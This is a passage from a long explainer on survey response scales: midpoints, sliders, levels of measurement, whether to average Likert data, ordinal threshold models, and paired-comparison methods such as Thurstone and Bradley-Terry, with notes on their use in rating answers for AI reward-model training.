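The researchers randomly assigned another 2,970 people in the United States and Britain to one version or the other. Average alpha was 0.83 with the midpoint and 0.82 without it. A single underlying dimension accounted for 39.3 per cent of the variation in answers with the midpoint and 36.4 per cent without it. These results slightly favour keeping the midpoint, but the comparison has the same weakness as Simms's, because the version with a midpoint also had more options.

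Older experiments on political questions mostly found that a midpoint draws people from both sides. According to *Middle alternatives revisited*, Schuman and Presser found little change in the balance between the sides when they left out middle options such as keeping marijuana laws "the same as now". Two other teams found small changes in no consistent direction. A midpoint that describes an actual policy is easier to interpret than "neither agree nor disagree", since few people would choose it to mean they have no opinion.

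Later work has tended to support a midpoint. In six telephone surveys, Wang and Krosnick compared questions with and without one. Leaving it out made the data worse when the middle option was "about equally" or "fair", and never improved the data for a variety of unipolar questions. *Should survey Likert scales include neutral response categories* reports a randomised experiment in which the research organisation RAND asked teachers about their schools. On nearly two thirds of the items, an identifiable group of teachers with similar underlying views preferred the neutral option. RAND's researchers recommend offering it on new scales, and removing it only if a large enough sample shows that people don't use it.

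Another approach is to offer the midpoint and then ask those who choose it whether they lean either way. Wang and Krosnick found a marginally significant improvement from this when the middle option was "neither good nor bad". But Malhotra and Krosnick advised against it in earlier work on two-sided scales, and *Middle alternatives revisited* reports that their follow-up question did not significantly improve accuracy. Asking *why* someone chose the midpoint seems more useful on obscure topics, though it makes interviews longer and more expensive.

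A midpoint is the better default for opinion surveys, because being neutral is often a reasonable position. An even number of options makes more sense when people have just examined what they are judging and the researcher wants to record even slight preferences, which is one reason some AI developers use eight options for comparing two answers. The drawback is that the researcher can no longer tell who had no preference.

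### Words, numbers and sliders

A researcher can label every option in words, label only the end points, or use numbers without words. When every option is labelled, people know what each one is supposed to mean, and two people who choose "fairly good" have at least read the same description. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points*, a review for survey designers, reports that labelling tends to bring the largest improvements among people with less education. Labelling also seems to make answers less sensitive to features of a question unrelated to its topic. But a meta-analysis that the review cites found no significant effect on validity.

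The more options a scale has, the harder it is to find a verbal label for each. Simms doubts that people can distinguish "strongly agree" from "very strongly agree", which a nine-option scale may require. Preston and Colman avoided the problem by printing a row of numbers with "very poor" at one end and "very good" at the other. That makes it easy to add options, but each person must decide what a 7 out of 9 means. The choice of numbers can matter too, since a row from −3 to +3 suggests two opposing sides, while a row from 1 to 7 can also be read as running from a little to a lot.

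A slider has no separate options. People mark a point on a line between two descriptions, and its distance from one end is their score. Researchers used such lines before Likert's scale existed, but they had to measure every mark with a ruler. Computers now do the measuring. Yang and colleagues got their highest reliability from a slider.

Simms and colleagues found no such advantage, and Simms said that having a precise scale does not mean people can make precise estimates. Yang and colleagues point out that the earlier study cut the slider's 1,000 positions into equal segments before calculating reliability, which may have lost useful detail. Their own statistical model used the exact positions. That could explain part of the disagreement, but their slider improved on the 101-option scale by only about 0.01. Some of the extra consistency may also reflect each person's habits in placing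 the marker.

Phrase completions are another alternative, in which the person finishes a sentence by choosing a number from 0 to 10 instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. For example, "My last bus journey was…" might run from 0 for "not at all comfortable" to 10 for "as comfortable as I can imagine". The numbers measure comfort directly, whereas agreement can be ambiguous. A passenger who disagrees that the journey was "fairly comfortable" may have found it painful or luxurious. The midpoint, 5, means a moderate amount of comfort, so this format suits unipolar questions better than a choice between two opposing sides.

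## From ordered categories to numbers

Researchers usually store "agree" as 4 and "strongly agree" as 5. As labels, these numbers show only the order of the options, but doing arithmetic with them assumes that the steps between options are equal. If one passenger moves from 4 to 5 on a question about the bus timetable and another moves from 2 to 1, the average stays the same, so anyone who relies on it is treating the two changes of opinion as equally large.

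Averaging several people's answers also assumes that they all use the options in the same way, but most of the long dispute about Likert data is over whether the steps between options are equal.

### Stevens's four levels

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens responded in 1946 with four levels of measurement, the middle two being ordinal and interval.

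| Level | What the researcher can establish | Changes that do no harm | Statistics it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Counts, most common category | Bus route numbers |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any that keep the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation, correlation | Degrees Celsius |
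| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Length |

Each level also permits the statistics in the rows above it. Stevens's rule permits a statistic if it keeps its meaning under every harmless change. If nine people line up in order of their answers, the fifth person stays in the middle however a researcher renumbers the options, as long as the options keep their order. But a person whose answer equals the mean may end up above or below it after the renumbering. The rule therefore allows the median for ordinal data and forbids the mean.

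Stevens was more lenient than many of the people who cite him. He thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, psychologists should not compute means from them. But he granted that doing so often led to fruitful results, and that outlawing it "would probably serve no good purpose". He noted that the size of the error depends on how unequal the steps on the scale are.

A strict reading of the rule also excludes rank-order correlation, a standard tool for ordinal data. Stevens put it at the interval level because it treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) objected that designers of statistical software were reviving the four levels without addressing criticisms as old as the typology.

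### When an average misleads

Suppose two groups of passengers rate a new timetable from 1 to 5. Everyone in group X answers 3. In group Y, half answer 2 and half answer 5. Group Y has the higher average, 3.5 compared with 3.

Renumbering the five options as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 keeps their order and changes nobody's answer, but X's average is now 4 and Y's is still 3.5, so X leads.

This is because a group's average equals the number assigned to the lowest option plus an amount for each step up the scale. That amount is the gap between the two neighbouring options multiplied by the share of the group that chose the upper one or anything higher.

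| Step | Share of X above it | Share of Y above it | Length, original numbers | Length, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

X gains on the step from 2 to 3, and Y gains on the two steps from 3 to 5. Y therefore leads only if the distance from 3 to 5 is greater than the distance from 2 to 3. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the answers.

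The median doesn't help here. Y's responses are evenly split, so its median could be anywhere between 2 and 5, and one more respondent could move it to 2 or 5.

The table also shows when renumbering can't change which group has the higher average. If one group has at least as large a share above every step as the other, and a larger share above at least one, its average is higher under any numbering that keeps the order. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for it before comparing averages or medians.

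In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad. The counts from "never" to "always" are 40, 15, 5, 10 and 30 for the Marines, and 5, 12, 19, 44 and 20 for the students. The students' average is higher, at 3.62 against 2.75, but more Marines than students are always sad, so neither group dominates. Renumbering the answers could put the Marines ahead, but only if the step from "often" to "always" were almost ten times as large as each of the others, which few people would accept. The average has a more serious fault here, which is that it hides how many Marines answered "never" or "always".

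So it matters how unequal the steps are. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and then to place the eleven options along a line at the distances they'd had in mind. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. People's steps were only moderately unequal. The preferred estimate of the average score was 0.174, compared with about 0.3 for sliders placed at random.

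The renumbering that put X ahead of Y scores 0.35 on the same index. A less extreme one, with the options at 1, 2.09, 3.55, 4.27 and 5, scores 0.17 and already produces a tie. The comparison is rough because the number of options differs, and people's steps would also have to be unequal in the right places. Still, people wouldn't have to use the scale in an unusual way to overturn Y's lead.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed about 28,000 estimated effects from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. They could reverse the direction of about 25 per cent of the results with a plausible renumbering, and about 60 per cent if they allowed any numbering that kept the order. Of the results significant at the 0.1 per cent level, roughly 95 per cent stayed significant at the 5 per cent level under any numbering. Comparisons of size, such as how much income would make up for being unemployed, depended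 much more on the numbering. The steps therefore matter much less to a researcher who wants to know only the direction of a large, precisely measured effect than to one who wants to know its size.

### The dispute over averaging

In *Likert Scales: How to (Ab)use Them*, a commentary for medical educators, Jamieson (2004) argued that researchers should not routinely average such answers. The average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", she wrote, and giving the words whole numbers doesn't change that. She recommended reporting the median or the most common answer, along with the percentage choosing each option, and using statistical tests designed for ranks. She also pointed out that students' answers often cluster at one end of the scale or split into two groups, which makes the usual tests questionable even if the steps between options are equal.

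Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, replied that critics like Jamieson fail to distinguish a single item from a scale made of many. They argued that a sum over at least eight reasonably related items produces interval data, just as a molecule has properties that its atoms lack. They also cited simulations of the F-test, which checks whether the averages of several groups differ more than chance would explain. The test gave sound results even when the data broke its assumptions, though a large enough difference in spread between the groups could bias it. They largely agreed with Jamieson about single items, saying that researchers should only very rarely analyse one alone.

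Norman made a broader defence in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010). He cited studies going back to the 1930s to argue that the common statistical tests are robust to small samples, skewed data and ordinal answers. *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable* (2025) reports a simulation in which answers on scales with five or more options behaved much like the underlying continuous quantity.

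Robustness is only a partial answer to the objection. A robust test reliably shows whether a difference between two averages is due to chance. If groups X and Y each had a thousand members, their difference would clearly not be due to chance, yet its direction would still depend on how the researcher numbered the options. Williams draws a related distinction in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) between Stevens's concern, which was what the numbers mean, and the assumptions of statistical tests, which rarely involve that meaning. In much of the dispute, one side defends the tests while the other attacks the interpretation.

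Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, addressed the two questions together by simulating people's underlying attitudes as well as their answers. A metric model treats the option numbers as true quantities. They found that such a model could produce false alarms (differences that don't exist), misses (real differences it fails to detect) and reversals. They also surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned "Likert" and analysed ordinal data had used a metric model.

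An invented example shows how all three errors can arise. Suppose people rate an unpopular plan from 1, "strongly disapprove", to 5, "strongly approve". Attitudes within each group follow a bell curve, and people choose the next option up when their attitude passes each of the thresholds 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Group | Average attitude | Standard deviation of attitudes | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
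| A | 0 | 1 | 1.56 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2.10 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 | 1.80 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 1.56 |

Groups A and B have the same average attitude, but B's average answer is higher, so a researcher would see a difference that doesn't exist. D approves considerably less than A, but their average answers are the same, so a researcher would miss the difference. C approves less than A but has a higher average answer. These errors occur because the lowest option combines everyone below 0.5, which hides how far down the more varied groups extend. Unequal steps are not the cause, since the thresholds are evenly spaced.

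Adding items doesn't necessarily help. Using twenty items with these same thresholds would reduce random error but leave the average answers as they are in the table. For this reason, Liddell and Kruschke reject the idea that averaging over items solves the problem. Their warning is weaker when items differ, because an item that nearly everyone approves of produces errors in the opposite direction. Likert's own finding that simple and elaborate scoring give nearly the same results came from sums over varied items.

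Syiem and Velloso (2026) report in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that researchers now largely agree that metric models are unsuitable for single items but still disagree about sums. This distinction between single items and sums seems right. Sums over many varied items are usually safe to average, provided the answers don't cluster at one end and the groups have similar spreads. There is much less reason to trust the average answer to a single item.

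Researchers still differ in how they analyse ordinal data. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and counted 257 tests of ordinal data that involved several groups or factors, of which 71 were versions of analysis of variance, which compares averages. Some rank-based tests also treat the distances between options as meaningful. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the papers used most often to compare two sets of answers, starts by subtracting one answer from the other.

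### The threshold model

A researcher can avoid choosing numbers for the options by modelling how an opinion turns into an answer. Walker and Duncan proposed one such model in 1967. According to *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), the political scientists McKelvey and Zavoina developed another in 1975 to study how members of Congress had voted on the 1965 Medicare bill.

Let *s* be a person's underlying judgement, an unobservable position on a continuous line. When the person answers, passing influences such as mood or a misread word add a random error *e*, so their answer depends on *s* + *e*. A question with *K* options divides the line at *K* − 1 thresholds in increasing order, τ₁, τ₂ and so on. The person chooses option 1 if *s* + *e* is at or below τ₁, option 2 if it is above τ₁ but not above τ₂, and so on up to option *K* if it is above the last threshold.

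An answer at or below option *k* therefore means that *s* + *e* ≤ τₖ, which is the same as *e* ≤ τₖ − *s*. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*, then

P(answer at or below *k*) = *F*(τₖ − *s*)

The probability of choosing exactly option *k* is the probability of answering at or below *k* minus the probability of answering at or below the option beneath it:

P(answer is *k*) = *F*(τₖ − *s*) − *F*(τₖ₋₁ − *s*)

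For option 1 the second term is 0, and for option *K* the first term is 1. The model is called an ordered probit if the errors follow a normal distribution, and an ordered logit if they follow the logistic distribution, for which *F*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The two curves have similar shapes and usually lead to similar conclusions. The judgement *s* can be an attitude or, in AI training, a reward difference.

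Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, apply the model to 829 answers to a 2006 American survey question about whether the government should fund stem-cell research. Among the 272 people with moderate religious beliefs, 25 said "definitely not", 41 "probably not", 135 "probably" and 71 "definitely".

For one group, the thresholds follow directly from these counts, as in Likert's sigma method. The shares of moderates at or below each of the first three options are 9.2, 24.3 and 73.9 per cent. If the moderates' *s* is set to 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the thresholds are −1.33, −0.70 and 0.64. Since each group has only one *s* here, the error also includes differences of opinion within the group.

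With several groups, a computer looks for the thresholds and values of *s* that together make the observed answers most probable. Bürkner and Vuorre used a Bayesian version, which also accounts for how plausible each value was beforehand. The groups share the same thresholds and differ only in *s*. The estimated thresholds were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57. Compared with moderates, *s* was 0.31 higher for religious liberals and 0.24 lower for fundamentalists. The probability that a liberal answers "definitely" is therefore 1 − *F*(0.57 − 0.31), or 40 per cent.

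| Group | | Definitely not | Probably not | Probably | Definitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | Observed | 15% | 20% | 44% | 21% |
| | Model | 16% | 19% | 45% | 21% |
| Moderate | Observed | 9% | 15% | 50% | 26% |
| | Model | 11% | 16% | 45% | 28% |
| Liberal | Observed | 8% | 11% | 39% | 42% |
| | Model | 6% | 11% | 43% | 40% |

Five estimated numbers reproduce the nine free percentages quite well. They also suggest that the options cover unequal ranges of opinion, since "probably" spans 1.21 units and "probably not" only 0.61.

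### What the model leaves open

No amount of data can determine the model's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every *s* and every threshold leaves each difference τₖ − *s*, and so every predicted answer, unchanged. Doubling every *s*, threshold and error does not change the predictions either. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. Bürkner and Vuorre put the moderates at 0 and set the standard deviation of the errors to 1, so the liberals' lead of 0.31 means 0.31 standard deviations. An ordered logit uses errors with a standard deviation of about 1.81, so its estimates are larger but mean much the same thing.

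The spacing of the thresholds also depends on the assumed shape of *F*. With only one group, any continuous curve can match the observed shares exactly with suitable thresholds, so the data can't be used to test the choice of *F*. With several groups, the choice can be partly tested, because a single shift has to account for the changes in all the options.

The model doesn't quite fit the liberals' answers, since more of them chose each extreme than it predicts. When Bürkner and Vuorre let the spread of opinion vary between groups, they estimated a standard deviation of 1.26 for liberals, compared with 1 for moderates, and the liberals' lead rose to 0.41. The fit improved only slightly.

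Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that unless two groups have exactly equal spreads, stretching one end of the underlying line can reverse which group has the higher average. The threshold model avoids assigning arbitrary numbers to the options, but averaging *s* still assumes that equal distances along the line represent equal amounts of opinion.

In the stem-cell estimates, replacing *s* with −e^(−1.5*s*) produces such a reversal. Everyone stays in the same order, but each unit of the line counts about 4.5 times as much as the unit above it, which stretches the lower end so much that the moderates come out ahead. Their advantage comes entirely from positions below about −1.58. This is the only part of the line where the model places a larger share of liberals than of moderates, because liberals are more spread out. The lowest threshold in this version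 of the model is −1.36, so everyone below −1.58 gives the same answer, "definitely not", and the survey contains no direct evidence about their exact positions.

At every step between the four options, a larger share of liberals than of moderates answered above it, so no renumbering of the options can reverse the liberals' lead. Bond and Lang are right that the ranking of averages rests on an assumption, but the assumption needed to overturn this ranking is hard to believe. Researchers who want to avoid the problem can compare the groups' medians on the underlying line, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* proposes, because stretching the line doesn't change which median is higher.

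### Many items at once

The polytomous Rasch model is a related model for questionnaires with many items. It gives each person one position, θ, and each item its own set of thresholds, and it compares neighbouring options in pairs. If a person chooses either option *k* or the one above it, the probability that they choose the higher one is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δₖ)), where δₖ is that item's threshold between the two. The model appeals to researchers mainly because they can estimate people's positions separately from the items' thresholds. When the model holds, Likert's simple sum of a person's answers also keeps all the information those answers contain about θ, although equal differences in the total still needn't be equal differences in θ. Bürkner and Vuorre value these mathematical properties but know of no convincing account of how people would come to answer in this way. The estimated thresholds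 can also be in the wrong order. David Andrich, who helped develop the model, took this as a sign that the options themselves were out of order, but Adams and colleagues proved in 2012 that this doesn't follow.

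## Comparing two things, by choice or by grade

A reader who can't decide whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 can often say at once that it is better than another essay. That choice doesn't show how much better it is, but researchers have known since the 1920s how to work out distances from many such choices. Grading the comparison is a shortcut, because people report the distance themselves.

### How choices reveal distances

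Thurstone set out the method in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). It relies on people being inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples many times won't always prefer the same one, because each sample seems better on some occasions than on others. Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of each sample form a bell curve around a typical value, which is the sample's position on the scale. People nearly always prefer the better of two samples that are far apart, but they often prefer the worse one when the samples are close, because the impressions overlap.

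The simplest version of the model assumes that the impressions of all samples are equally variable and independent. The distance between A and B is then √2 × *x*, where *x* is the point on a standard bell curve that has A's share of the wins below it. If A wins 73 per cent of the time, *x* is 0.61 and the distance is 0.87 standard deviations.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a logistic curve instead. If A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

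P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

A score difference of 0 gives A a 50 per cent probability of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. A researcher can invert the formula to get scores from choices. If A wins a share *p* of the comparisons, the difference is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 73 wins out of 100 imply a difference of about 1.

The two models' predictions rarely differ by much. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 88 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 89 per cent.

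Measuring a distance this way takes many judgements. Even when A wins 73 of 100 judgements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. If people judge the pair only once and A wins, the model's fit keeps improving however far apart it places A and B, so the single choice is evidence that A is ahead but not of how far.

Very lopsided results also give imprecise estimates, and Thurstone warned against giving a share of 99 per cent the same weight as one of 55 per cent. In the Bradley–Terry model, a drop from 99 wins to 98 out of 100 reduces the estimated difference by 0.70, while a drop from 55 to 54 reduces it by 0.04.

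In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone writes that one observer would ideally judge every pair several hundred times. Few people would put up with that, so researchers usually pool many people's choices. In one experiment, Thurstone gave several hundred students 20 nationalities in pairs and asked which of each pair they would rather associate with. This was a demanding test of whether a single scale can describe the choices, because 20 positions on the scale had to reproduce the share of students who chose each nationality in all 190 pairs, to within the margins of error.

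Pooling people's judgements can hide firm disagreement between them. If 73 out of 100 people choose A over B, all 100 may lean slightly towards A but waver, or 73 may firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The estimated difference between A and B is 1 in both cases. Thurstone accepted pooling as long as prejudices for or against particular features didn't split the group.

The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. If a researcher lines up 20 essays and compares only neighbours, the estimated distance between the first and last is a sum of 19 estimates, and their errors accumulate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that such a chain is a poor design, and that spreading the same number of comparisons evenly over all the pairs is one of the best.

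### Ties and grades

Thurstone's method allowed no ties. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, credits Rao and Kupper with extending the Bradley–Terry model to include them in 1967, and cites a related model that Davidson published in 1970. Rao and Kupper's version is a threshold model with three options, in which people call a tie when the difference they perceive lies between −*t* and +*t*. If A's true lead is 1 and *t* is 0.5, A wins 62 per cent of the time, B wins 18 per cent, and 20 per cent are ties. The odds of A winning rather than B are 3.4 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for the same lead in the original model. Davidson's version keeps the original odds when there is a winner.

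The statistician Henry Scheffé had already published a method for more detailed grades in 1952. Judges compare each pair on a seven-point scale, scored from −3 to +3. Half the judges see item A first and half see item B first, so the researcher can separate a preference for A from a preference for whichever item comes first. The researcher then gives each item a value, chosen so that the differences between values match the average scores as closely as possible. Like any average of grades, this method treats the steps between grades as equal.

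Agresti applied threshold models to comparisons of this kind, using data from 30 secretaries who compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs. When they compared brands 3 and 4, twelve strongly preferred brand 3, thirteen moderately preferred it and one mildly preferred it. Three had no preference, and one moderately preferred brand 4.

In one of his models, brand 3 leads brand 4 by 1.94, and a secretary reports a strong preference when the difference she perceives exceeds 2.40. The probability of that is 1 / (1 + e^(2.40 − 1.94)), or 39 per cent. The model predicts between 11 and 12 strong preferences for brand 3, and the actual number was 12.

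The thresholds on the other side are mirror images, because swapping the two brands should only reverse the answer. Zero therefore means that the two things are equally good, provided the order in which people see them has no effect. This is an advantage over single ratings, for which the zero of a threshold model is arbitrary.

The table below compares three summaries of the ribbon data. The win shares and the average-score values are calculated from the counts Agresti printed.

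| Brand | Share of wins, ignoring ties | Value from average scores (Scheffé's scoring) | Value from the threshold model (Agresti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 41% | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 15% | −1.08 | −1.05 |

The last two columns use different units, so their numbers are nearly identical only by coincidence, but their relative distances are similar. Counting wins also gives the same order. With 30 judgements of every pair, the choices alone give a lot of information about distance. Grades should matter more when only one or two people judge each pair.

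Agresti likens the gain from grading to the advantage of a test that ranks differences by size over one that only counts their signs. When differences follow a bell curve and are small on average, the ranking test needs about two thirds as many observations, so 100 finely graded comparisons could give as much information as about 150 binary choices. This estimate assumes that people have many grades to choose from and use them consistently.

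The ribbon data couldn't show whether the steps between grades were equal. When Agresti estimated the steps from the data, the step from "no preference" to "mild" was almost five times as long as the step from "mild" to "moderate". But even with 300 judgements, this model fitted no better than one with equal steps.

Repeated judgements by the same person can also mislead. In another of Agresti's experiments, 53 students compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi on a five-grade scale. An analysis that treated all the judgements as independent found a difference between the drinks that chance would produce only about 2 per cent of the time. Allowing for each student having made three judgements raised this to about 18 per cent.

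### What strength adds

Knowing how strongly someone prefers one thing to another can reveal their preferences between things they never compared. Suppose a person finds answer A far better than C but only slightly better than B. Two binary choices would show that A beats both, but not how B compares with C. But if A leads C by 2 and B by 0.3, then B leads C by 1.7, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person would choose B over C 85 per cent of the time. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use this inference in *ResponseRank*, a paper on training reward models, to explain why preference strength is useful.

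The inference works only if all the judgements refer to the same scale. If the person compared A with C for accuracy and A with B for style, B could still be less accurate than C. The inference can also fail when the two grades come from different people, because one person's "slightly better" may be another's "far better".

Strength also matters when the outcome of a decision is uncertain. If a person can simply pick one of three outcomes, it is enough to know which they like best. But suppose they must choose between a safe action that always has a mediocre outcome and a risky one that has a good outcome nine times in ten and a terrible one otherwise. The risky action is better on average if

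0.9 × (good − mediocre) > 0.1 × (mediocre − terrible)

Suppose someone can either have the middle of three outcomes for certain or take a risk with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst. If they value the outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, they should take the risk, because the expected gain over the middle outcome is 4.5 and the expected loss is 0.5. If the values are 10, 9 and −90, the expected gain falls to 0.9 and the expected loss rises to 9.9, so they should choose the middle outcome. Binary choices between the outcomes would look identical in both cases because the ranking is the same.

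### Strength and confidence

The share of people who choose A depends on how reliably they can tell A from B, which isn't the same as how much better A is. Suppose two copies of an answer differ only by a spelling mistake in one of them. Almost everyone would confidently choose the clean copy, although it is barely better. If 99 out of 100 people do, the Bradley–Terry model puts the copies 4.6 apart.

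Suppose one answer gives a safe dose of a medicine and another gives ten times that dose. The answers differ enormously in value, but people with no medical knowledge might split 60 to 40 between them, which implies a difference of only 0.4.

Thurstone's full law can deal with both cases:

distance = *x* √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of people's impressions of the two items, and *r* is the correlation between those impressions. A reader in a generous mood thinks better of both copies of the answer, so *r* is close to 1 and the variation almost cancels out when the two are compared. If the copies are 0.1 apart, σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1 and *r* is 0.999, the clean copy wins 99 per cent of the time. If the impressions were uncorrelated, it would win only 53 per cent of the time. The simplest version of Thurstone's model sets *r* to zero, and the Bradley–Terry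 model has no term for it.

Differences in variability have a similar effect. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens where one gap between neighbours is 1.5 times as large as the other. People still choose the better specimen 71 per cent of the time in both pairs, because their impressions vary more in the pair with the larger gap.

Thurstone argued that *r* is probably near zero for complex things such as handwriting. Seeing an unusually fine sample can make the other sample look worse, which partly offsets the effect of the reader's mood. His argument seems reasonable for separate pieces of work, but not for two versions of the same text.

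A graded comparison should avoid the problem, since a person can be certain that the clean copy is "slightly better". But some people may use "much better" to mean "definitely better", and the grade won't show which they meant. Researchers can reduce the confusion by asking about confidence separately. Kaufmann and colleagues look for indirect signs of strength, such as response times, partly because explicit strength ratings take extra effort and require people to assess their own judgements.

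### Ordering differences

A person who says that A is better than B by more than C is better than D is comparing two differences. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out when such judgements are enough to produce a numerical scale. (Utility is the economists' term for how much someone values something.) They assume that a person can say which of two things they prefer and which of two differences is larger, and they require the answers to satisfy eleven axioms.

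Some of the axioms require consistency. If one difference is no larger than a second, and the second is no larger than a third, then the first is no larger than the third. Another axiom requires differences to add up. Suppose B lies between A and C in value, and E between D and F. If the difference between A and B is no larger than the difference between D and E, and the difference between B and C is no larger than the difference between E and F, then the difference between A and C is no larger than the difference between D and F.

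The remaining axioms mostly ensure that there are enough things to compare. For any two things, there must be a third exactly halfway between them in value, and a finite number of small steps must be enough to cover any difference.

Suppes and Winet proved that numbers then exist whose order matches the person's preferences and whose differences match the person's ordering of differences. These numbers are interval data in Stevens's sense, because only their zero and unit are arbitrary. The person never has to state a number. If we set the worst thing at 0 and the best at 100, the thing the person judges halfway between them must be 50, and further midpoints give 25 and 75.

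Graded comparisons provide a rough version of this ordering. If a person finds A much better than C and slightly better than B, the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from A to B. But an eight-point scale distinguishes only four sizes of gap, so gaps of many different sizes get the same grade. Real sets of answers are also finite, so they can't contain every midpoint. Suppes and Winet acknowledged this limit for an example with six household appliances, but expected the approximation to improve as more items were added.

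Some economists deny that such differences can be measured. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* argues that psychological magnitudes have no objective unit, and that a choice shows only that someone prefers one alternative to another. The theorem weakens the argument about units, since it builds a scale without assuming a unit.

Suppes and Winet answered the argument about choice by describing choices that would reveal differences in preference. In one example, a housewife has a toaster and a floor waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She should make the trade that gains her more. This assumes that owning one appliance doesn't change the value of another. They also suggested using gambles with even odds, or asking how much money someone would pay for each exchange. In *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility*, Mongin and Baccelli identify Suppes's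 distinctive position as the view that utility represents differences in preference but still has an empirical link to choices.

A person who marks "much better" on a form makes no trade, so the grade depends entirely on introspection. Suppes and Winet thought introspection acceptable in some fields, such as welfare economics. But people may not have a stable sense of how much better one thing is than another, and may give a grade only because the form requires one. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether a person's grades add up as the axiom requires. Grades that often fail the test don't measure distances on a single scale, even if they are sincere.

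The same doubt applies to AI training. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) say that RLHF assumes all preferences can be quantified. They note that a minority of economists think preferences are too hard to measure, partly because people also have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't.

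### Separate ratings or direct comparisons

A researcher could have people rate each item separately and subtract one rating from the other, instead of asking them to judge the difference. Whether this works as well depends on how people behave in the two tasks.

Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), compared ratings with rankings, which are in effect many comparisons at once. They used data from an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, in which people judged 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and good manners. Some people chose the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. Others rated every quality on five options from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The two methods put the qualities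 in a similar order overall, but the patterns of difference between individuals were not the same.

The scoring explains part of this. With the rankings, everyone's 13 scores add up to 39, so a person who moves obedience up has to move something else down, which makes the correlations between qualities more negative. Ratings make them more positive because some people call everything important.

*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a paper on the same experiment, cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating. It also cites earlier work in which rankings were slightly more stable over time but ratings had somewhat higher predictive validity. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) later reported further evidence that ratings were more valid.

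Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. Shah and colleagues tested whether ratings therefore contain at least as much information as comparisons, in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, with a tie as half an error. Two of the tasks, which involved slogans and search results, had no correct answers, so for those the error is how often workers disagreed with each other.

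| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
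| Quality of advertising slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
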